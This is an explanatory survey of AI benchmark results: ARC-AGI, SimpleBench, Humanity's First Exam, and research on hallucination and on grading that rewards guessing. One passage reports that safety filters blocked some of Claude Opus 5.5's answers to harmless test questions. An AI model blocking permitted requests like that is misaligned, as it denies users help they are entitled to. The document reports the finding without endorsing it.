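The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The best entry in the 2024 competition, a specialised system, reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters while it works on the test puzzles.

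In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 far exceeded these scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 puzzles that the foundation had not published:

| Answers sampled per puzzle | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

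ARC Prize calculates the cost per puzzle from the number of tokens used and their retail price. It publishes the cost beside the score because a system can often do better by making many more attempts. Here, about 172 times as much computation halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

The dollar figures depend on an assumed price, since OpenAI had not put this version of o3 on sale. The table uses the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which ARC Prize adopted a year later. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded the original estimate of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. The differences between systems are still far larger than this uncertainty. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a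 thousandfold in efficiency.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. In ARC Prize's tests, it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize concluded that developers could not have reached the December result by giving GPT-4 more computing power. According to its 2026 technical report, the newest LLMs without test-time reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. On this test, then, scaling up pretraining achieved little until developers also trained models to reason at length.

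### The second and third versions

Competition teams reached the target score on ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. Entries in the yearly competition have to run offline on limited hardware, with a budget that ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 winner scored 24%. Large commercial models, which don't have to meet that limit, soon did better. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports 69–75% for Claude Opus 4.6. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four competition teams passed the 85% target in December 2026 and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

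*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. It uses an open-weight model, compressed to run on four modest graphics processors. Several agents independently write and test programs to turn the example inputs into the example outputs, then pass their solutions to another agent for revision. Writing a guessed rule as a program lets the agents check it, since a wrong rule will usually fail on one of the examples.

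On ARC-AGI-3, no leading model scored above 0.5% at its release in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% that spring. Scores then rose within months:

| Model | Results published | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
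| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The GPT-6 Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. It needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

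More reasoning per move also made the runs cheaper, because the model finished in fewer moves. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 to $16 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished.

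### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, but developers can train models for the grid puzzles. They can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions with a program, train on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with leading models on both grid versions, whether or not developers intended it.

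Its published evidence is suggestive. Gemini 3 Deep Think, working on a puzzle whose colours were given only as numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC-AGI matches those numbers to those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI material, which has been public since 2019, but not that it had trained on millions of imitations. OpenAI said it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet's rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had no version of o3 without that training to compare, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped.

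For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the hidden games harder than the 25 public ones and different in kind. It also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. These precautions make memorised solutions an unlikely explanation for the recent scores. However, the companies could still have trained their models on a wide variety of home-made games, and they keep their training data secret.

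### Seeing the grid

People see a grid as a picture, while an LLM may receive it as thousands of numbers. Low scores could therefore reflect poor perception rather than poor reasoning, especially as models also make visual errors on everyday pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested this idea by imitating the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. It had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games at launch.

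The gap is large, but perception may explain only part of it. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, the text versions could not preserve the spatial logic exactly, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it in few moves.

ARC Prize argues that perception was not the obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% on the same variant with software that a team at Duke University had built around it. However, that software let the model run Python code on the record of earlier screens, and code can find objects in a grid that a model would misread. The result therefore does not show whether the model needed help with perception or with something else.

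### Help from the software around the model

A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test. ARC Prize keeps its official harness plain because people can write their own understanding of the games into one, and the score then measures those people's intelligence. The Duke harness left Opus 4.6 at 0% on a different game. ARC Prize also released a program that gets a perfect score on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little such a score means. This weakens a result from NVIDIA (2026), whose agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from about 30% to 100% on those games.

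OpenAI objected that the official harness was too plain. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled after OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it became too long. The model also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

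OpenAI's objection is a good one, because neither setting contains any hint about the games and the human testers could remember what they had thought a minute earlier. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. The standard set-up, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, is better for comparing companies. The results with memory, which are close to perfect, are more informative about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

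### A moving target

Each time AI systems have done well on one version of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize has introduced a harder one. Critics have long complained that people stop counting an achievement as intelligence once a machine manages it. Chollet answered this complaint in 2019, before his own test was at issue. He argued that chess had never measured general intelligence in machines, so people who refused to count it had not changed their standard. In his view, only a test of learning across a broad range of tasks could measure general intelligence.

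That answer is harder to use for ARC-AGI, which François Chollet designed as such a test. He wrote in 2019 that a system with human-level results would probably be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. By 2024, ARC Prize was saying that passing would not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The foundation would recognize AGI when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. It calls the remaining gap between people and AI a moving target.

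This position is consistent, but it means that no score on any one version can settle the question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. One result supports this concern. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3, a far more versatile model, had scored no more than 3%.

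High scores have come sooner on each new version of ARC-AGI, which is evidence against a lasting gap in what models can do. ARC-AGI-1 was five years old when o3 scored 87.5%. Competition entries passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within 21 months of its release, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. Each version did expose a real weakness when it appeared. But low scores are expected at first when designers look for tasks that models fail, and those scores have been a poor guide to how long the weakness would last. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

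## Everyday questions asked again and again

People are more likely to ask a chatbot to count the mugs in a photograph than to solve a puzzle like those in ARC-AGI. Mistakes on such everyday questions attract attention because they look absurd given what else the model can do. In 2024, people shared screenshots in which leading models counted only two r's in "strawberry" or answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. A plausible cause of the first mistake is that a model receives the word as one or more tokens rather than as ten letters.

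A screenshot shows that a model failed once, but not how often it fails, because people rarely post correct answers. The tests SimpleBench and Humanity's First Exam measure these errors more systematically. On both, the best models now match or beat people on single attempts, but all still get some easy questions wrong, and the leading model usually gets the same ones wrong every time.

### Trick questions and nine people

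SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions covering space and time, social situations, and wording designed to mislead. In one public question, Beth puts four ice cubes into a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She added an average of five per minute while the pan was frying a crispy egg. The test-taker has to work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

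The right answer is 0, because ice melts in a pan hot enough to fry an egg. A solver who only does the arithmetic will find that an average of five over four minutes makes 20 cubes, so Beth must have added 11 in the third minute. Both 20 and 11 are among the options. The question requires no special knowledge, but the solver has to picture the scene before calculating.

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a description of the test by a research group that tracks AI progress, each of the 213 questions has six options, so guessing would score about 17%. Models answer every question five times, and the score is their average accuracy. The best scores rose quickly:

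| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 27.5% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |

The first four scores come from the SimpleBench leaderboard published in November 2025. On that leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about the same as guessing, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%. A score below the guessing rate suggests that the misleading options drew the model toward particular wrong answers. Reasoning training did not guarantee a good score, as the small reasoning model o1-mini reached only 18.1%. The SimpleBench team suspected that GPT-4o did badly because OpenAI had optimised it for mathematics and coding in ways that weakened its broader reasoning.

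Gemini 3.1 Pro led SimpleBench with 79.6%, as Doroshenko recorded in a newsletter on benchmark results, until Claude Fable 5 overtook it with 86.6%. GPT-6 Astra Pro was almost level at 86.5%. The last two scores come from *SimpleBench* (2026), a report by the browser company Tabbit on the leaderboard as it stood on 8 September. Tabbit has since marked them as unverified because it could not recheck the original. They are consistent, though, with a change on SimpleBench's own page, where the team has crossed out its statement that people outperform every tested model.

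The human baseline is 83.7%, from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics who each answered 25 random questions. The 95% confidence interval for their true average would be about 78% to 88% if all nine were equally able, and differences between people make it wider. Every leading score since Gemini 3.1 Pro's falls within that range. The best models have therefore roughly matched this small group, but the results don't show that they have overtaken people in general. The standard prompt also gives models a useful hint by describing them as experts who "always pick the most realistic answer".

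SimpleBench's average over five runs does not show whether a model misses the same questions every time or different ones.

### Four versions, four attempts each

Humanity's First Exam measures this directly. Google DeepMind launched it on 24 November 2026, and Kelly and colleagues report results for 18 models on 544 prompts. The prompts form 136 families of four, each including an original question called the seed. In 79 of the families, every prompt includes a picture. The models had to answer in a single reply, without web search or code.

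One public family uses pictures of coloured writing:

| Version | Writing in the picture | Colours to list | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A sentence | Second letter of each word, ignoring one-letter words | red, green, purple, orange, green, red |
| Variant 1 | A neon sign | Third letter of each word | green, yellow, white, blue, blue |
| Variant 2 | A phrase | Every vowel | red, blue, green, black |
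| Variant 3 | A whiteboard | Second consonant of each word | green, red, blue, green, blue |

These are new questions of the same kind, with different pictures, rules and answers. A model that solves three and fails the fourth is not necessarily inconsistent, as it would be if it solved a word problem but failed the same problem with a name changed.

The main score, family pass^4, estimates the chance of sixteen correct answers, four on each of a family's four prompts. Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times and applied the usual pass^k formula. A prompt gets 1 if all six answers were right, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were and 0 if fewer were. A family's score is the product of its four prompts' values, and the model's score is the average over all 136 families. A single mistake in a family's 24 runs therefore reduces its score from 1 to 1/3. Two mistakes reduce it to 1/9 if they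 are on different prompts, or 1/15 if they are on the same one.

These are some of the results, in per cent, with each model at its highest tested reasoning setting:

| Model | Single attempt (pass@1) | Right at least once in four (pass@4) | Right all four times (pass^4) | All sixteen right (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
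| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The top five models are right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but they average 85.8% on the strictest measure, which requires all sixteen answers to be right. This measure also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure. With only 136 families, the margins of error are about 4 to 8 points for most models, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

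Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same company, but Gemini 4 Neon scored higher than Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because Anthropic's safety filters blocked 1.6% of its answers to these harmless questions. Counting blocked and cut-off answers as correct would raise Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4%. Across all 18 models, 95% of failures were wrong answers rather than blocked or cut-off ones.

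### Inconsistent, or wrong every time?

Each of the top five models solved every family at least once. Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail these tasks. But this measure, family pass@4, requires only one correct answer out of sixteen, on any of four different questions, so a model that could read the neon sign but never the whiteboard would pass.

GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong in about 73 of its 3,264 runs, and most of those errors came from about 11 prompts that it practically never solved. Giving it four attempts at a question instead of one raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. A model that was right 97.8% of the time on every prompt, with independent errors, would get all sixteen answers to a prompt right only 70% of the time, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Asking this model again is therefore of little use, since it will usually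 repeat its mistake.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic. It solved 83.6% of prompts at least once in four attempts but only 52.6% all four times. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

The persistent errors are usually limited to one prompt in a family. Among the 12 best models, this was true of 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, and the model solved the other three prompts in every run. Different companies' models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, compared with 11 for the other three prompts together. Something in that picture or question must have misled most of the models, since neither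 chance nor a general inability to reason about space can explain why the errors were concentrated there.

A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong every time. Kelly and colleagues checked the failures with Claude Fable 5.2, which flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. But weaker models gave most of the wrong answers, so the figure may be higher for the top models. One faulty prompt can make a model fail an entire family, which lowers its score by 0.7 points, and about ten such prompts would account for all of GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall.

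### More reasoning helps less with pictures

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 173 of the 303 miscounts, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, repeatedly led to errors.

Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes by reading one wrong answer from each model on each prompt it failed. Because Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models under test, Kelly and colleagues repeated the classification with Gemini 4 Carbon, which chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of wrong answers to perception.

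In another 8% of wrong answers, models solved the familiar version of a riddle instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise, as they did when Malek and colleagues edited well-known puzzles. The smallest models made most of the errors in simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132 errors of this kind, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one.

Extra test-time compute reduced rule-following errors much more than perception errors. The table shows family pass^4 at each model's low and highest reasoning settings. The first category covers mathematics and rule-following and is mostly text.

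| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Mathematics and rules | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 77.7% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 95.8% → 97.5% | 81.8% → 77.3% |

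Companies count tokens differently, so token counts can be compared only within a row. Gemini 4 Neon did no better overall with more than twelve times as many tokens, probably because its low setting already allowed enough reasoning for questions this easy. Gemini 3.6 Flash shows the effect of the first increases in reasoning more clearly, scoring 8.0% overall with no reasoning, 36.6% with about 1,000 tokens and 44.7% with about 3,500.

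Averaged over the 18 models, a higher setting added 28.5 points on questions about obeying constraints, such as formatting rules, but only 1.9 points on counting objects. This is probably because a model can catch a missed rule by reasoning in writing, but that reasoning relies on what it has already taken from the picture. If it has read two overlapping keys as one, further steps will still give the wrong count. The models had no tools for enlarging part of a picture, so the test didn't measure how much a closer look would help.

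Newer models improved far more on pictures. Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, scored 30.5% on the vision families, and Fable 5.2 scored 62.4% two months later while using fewer reasoning tokens on average. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. We can't tell from these results alone whether the gains came from more training compute, better data or another change.

Most of the pictures came from a Gemini image generator and may contain oddities that photographs lack. This does not seem to have favoured Google's models, since OpenAI's models did best on the prompts with pictures.

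### Chosen because models failed

A score of 92.4% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would fail 7.6% of easy tasks in ordinary use, because every seed was chosen after at least one of five older models, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, had failed it. Each variant was then kept only if it was failed by at least one of seven models, the original five plus Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. When Kelly and colleagues cut the families from five prompts to four, they removed a variant with a known flaw if there was one, and otherwise the one that models solved most often.

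Kelly and colleagues do not report how many candidate questions the models answered perfectly, so readers cannot estimate the error rate on easy questions in general. A test made only of 300 easy questions that some model failed would look the same whether the question writers had rejected 9,700 others or 97 because every model answered them perfectly.

The filter is also less strict than it sounds. Each candidate question gets 20 attempts, four from each of five models. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of error, about a third of ordinary questions would qualify by producing at least one error. So some families probably qualified because a panel model made a chance error, while others reflect weaknesses that many models share.

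How the questions were selected affects the newest models' results less directly. Sixteen of the 18 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the researchers couldn't have chosen questions because those models failed them. They also did about equally well on seeds and variants. The test is therefore good evidence that some simple weaknesses persisted from one generation of models to the next, and comparisons among the newer models are reasonably fair.

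Tests of expert knowledge have the same complication. Chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests when Humanity's Last Exam appeared, and the University of Sydney attributes their much lower first scores on it to a similar filter. Future versions of Humanity's First Exam will probably use such a filter too. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes a public contest, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Winning entries should help shape later versions. This will keep the test difficult but make a falling score hard to interpret.

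### Nobody tested people the same way

On the 136 seeds in the final test, people gave 494 correct answers out of 544, or 90.8%. This slightly overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had discarded every seed that fewer than three of four people solved. Before this filtering, the human average was 80.3%. No one had to answer a whole family of questions, or the same question four times.

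If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly and made independent errors, the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row would be about 21%. Real people might do better, since someone who has understood a question can remember the answer, or worse, since sixteen similar questions are tedious. Without testing people on such a series, it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is below the human level or far above it. On single attempts, all of the top 12 models scored higher than the human average, although the models' scores also include the variants.

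People make different mistakes from the models. On all 315 seeds that had complete families before the human check, people were most accurate on vision questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rules (76%). The models showed the reverse order on the 136 final seeds, with 98% on mathematics and rules and 83% on vision. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left one out or added one. Three of four also named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, a mistake often associated with chatbots.

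The disagreement between people and models remains even on the seeds people find easiest. Of the 86 seeds that all four people solved, 60 were answered wrongly at least once by at least one of the 18 models. This is the study's best evidence that models have weaknesses people don't share. It also means that users can't predict where a model will fail from what seems easy to them.

### Mollick's view of the remaining gaps

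Two weeks before Google DeepMind launched its test, Mollick (2026) argued in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that simple errors are no longer the main weakness of leading models. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on long projects and called it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still found its abilities "jagged", or uneven, with gaps in taste and judgment.

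One of Mollick's projects was a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the result, even after cross-checking it with other AI systems. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

The same model was wrong on about 6% of attempts in Humanity's First Exam and had a family pass^4 of only 62.4% on vision. These results are compatible with Mollick's account, which describes one expert's experience with a handful of projects in writing, research and code and does not count errors. Most of the exam's prompts include pictures, and all of them were found by searching for failures. Mollick's project also gave Fable chances to correct itself, with some agents criticising every word of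 the course and others checking its claims against the sources. Humanity's First Exam counts only the first reply, which is also what a person gets after sending a chatbot a photograph and asking how many keys are on the ring.

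## Factual accuracy and knowing when not to answer

A question about a stranger's birthday, unlike a photograph of keys to be counted, doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. A model can answer only if it learned the date in training or can look it up. To be reliable on factual questions, a model therefore has to know many answers and decline to answer when it doesn't know. The best models of late 2026 know far more than those of a year earlier, but they still differ greatly in how often they guess.

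### Not knowing, guessing and misreporting

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known chemist. A model that lacks the date can respond that it doesn't have it, and the user can look elsewhere. If it invents a date, the user may believe it. A model can also get the date wrong even when the user has pasted in an obituary that states it.

Researchers call both the invented date and the misreported one hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt, as the misreported date does, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. Web search can supply a missing date, and a model can avoid inventing one by declining to answer, but neither helps when a model misreads a document in its prompt.

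Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

### Tests with short answers

The standard test of factual knowledge is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. It has 4,326 questions with short answers, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 of these questions, made partly because the original leaned toward certain topics and question formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both sets at the time, ahead of the newer GPT-5.

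*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test of questions that many users care about. Wikipedia supports every answer, so the facts were probably in the models' training data. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the creators kept only questions that were hard for models.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that only an expert would be expected to answer. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. For a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

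With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a questions that the model declined, the two main measures are:

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Suppose a model answers 79 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines nine. Its hallucination rate is 57%, because it gave wrong answers to 12 of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learned the answers to the nine questions it had declined, the rate would rise to 100%, although it had made no new mistakes.

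### Why rare facts produce errors

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining leads to guessing even if every statement in the training data is true. Their proof starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They turn any language model into a judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The judge then faces a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods. Its mistakes set a minimum for the model's own error rate:

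err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the chance that a statement the model produces is false.
- err_judge is the share of statements that the judge gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. It is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ is the gap between how often the model produces the statements that its judge accepts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

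Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model assigned too much total probability to the accepted statements, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, so training tends to reduce it. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

A good model can distinguish correct spellings from wrong ones because spelling follows patterns, so the bound allows a low error rate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for people missing from the training data, the judge can do little better than guess at random. This makes err_judge about one half and the minimum error rate close to 100%.

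Kalai and colleagues also derive a rule that, for arbitrary facts like these, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule relies on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen only once. The share of facts seen once therefore indicates how many facts the model has never seen.

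The exact bound is looser than the rule. With sr for the share of facts seen once and N for the number of training examples, it is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of the training examples concern a person whose birthday appears only once (sr) and the model's calibration error (δ) is zero, its guaranteed minimum error rate on birthdays is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million.

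The rule explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training data. But the titles of real books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, so the rule does not explain why models so often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Poor representation also explains some errors that reasoning can fix. DeepSeek-V3 gave two or three as the number of D's in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. More test-time compute helps here because the answer is in the question, but it can't give a model a birthday that wasn't in its training data.

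These theorems depend on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, does not define truth separately from the training source. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones but assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real training data contain errors, which should raise the error rate further. More importantly, the theorems apply only to pretrained models, before developers train them further to be useful and honest.

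### Grading that rewards a guess

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They examined ten influential tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench (which tests fixing real software), and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

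They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3:

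| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 |

Under right-or-wrong grading, the model should answer in every row. With the penalty, which the 2025 paper misprints as 2, it should decline if its chance of being right is below 75%. The AA-Omniscience index deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, so the threshold there is 50%.

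Two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models show how much the choice of grading matters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of their argument published in *Nature*, report these results on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −210 |
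| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −46 |

The older model, o4-mini, had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. It was ahead only because it guessed more. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% of questions and o4-mini on 20.2%.

### Telling models how they will be scored

The *Nature* article also reports a test of a simple remedy for guessing. A model answers each question twice and declines to answer if it judges that its two answers disagree. The results below are percentages on SimpleQA when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong and declined answers were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

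| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third of Claude's. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Most of the remaining wrong answers are presumably ones that a model gave twice, which repetition can't expose.

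Another result from the same experiment suggests that incentives aren't the whole problem. Even when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but still answered so many questions that declining all of them would have scored higher. They evidently overestimated their chances of being right. Years of right-or-wrong grading may have trained them to do this, but the experiment changed only the prompts, so it can't identify the cause.

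Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a test that leaves the scoring unstated is closer to ordinary use. Their three categories also don't cover hedged answers such as "I would guess".

At least one prominent ranking has moved in the direction they recommend. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% of its main index and a low hallucination rate at a separate 5%. A model can therefore improve its score by declining to answer, though most of the index still measures success at tasks.

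### Larger models that avoided fewer questions

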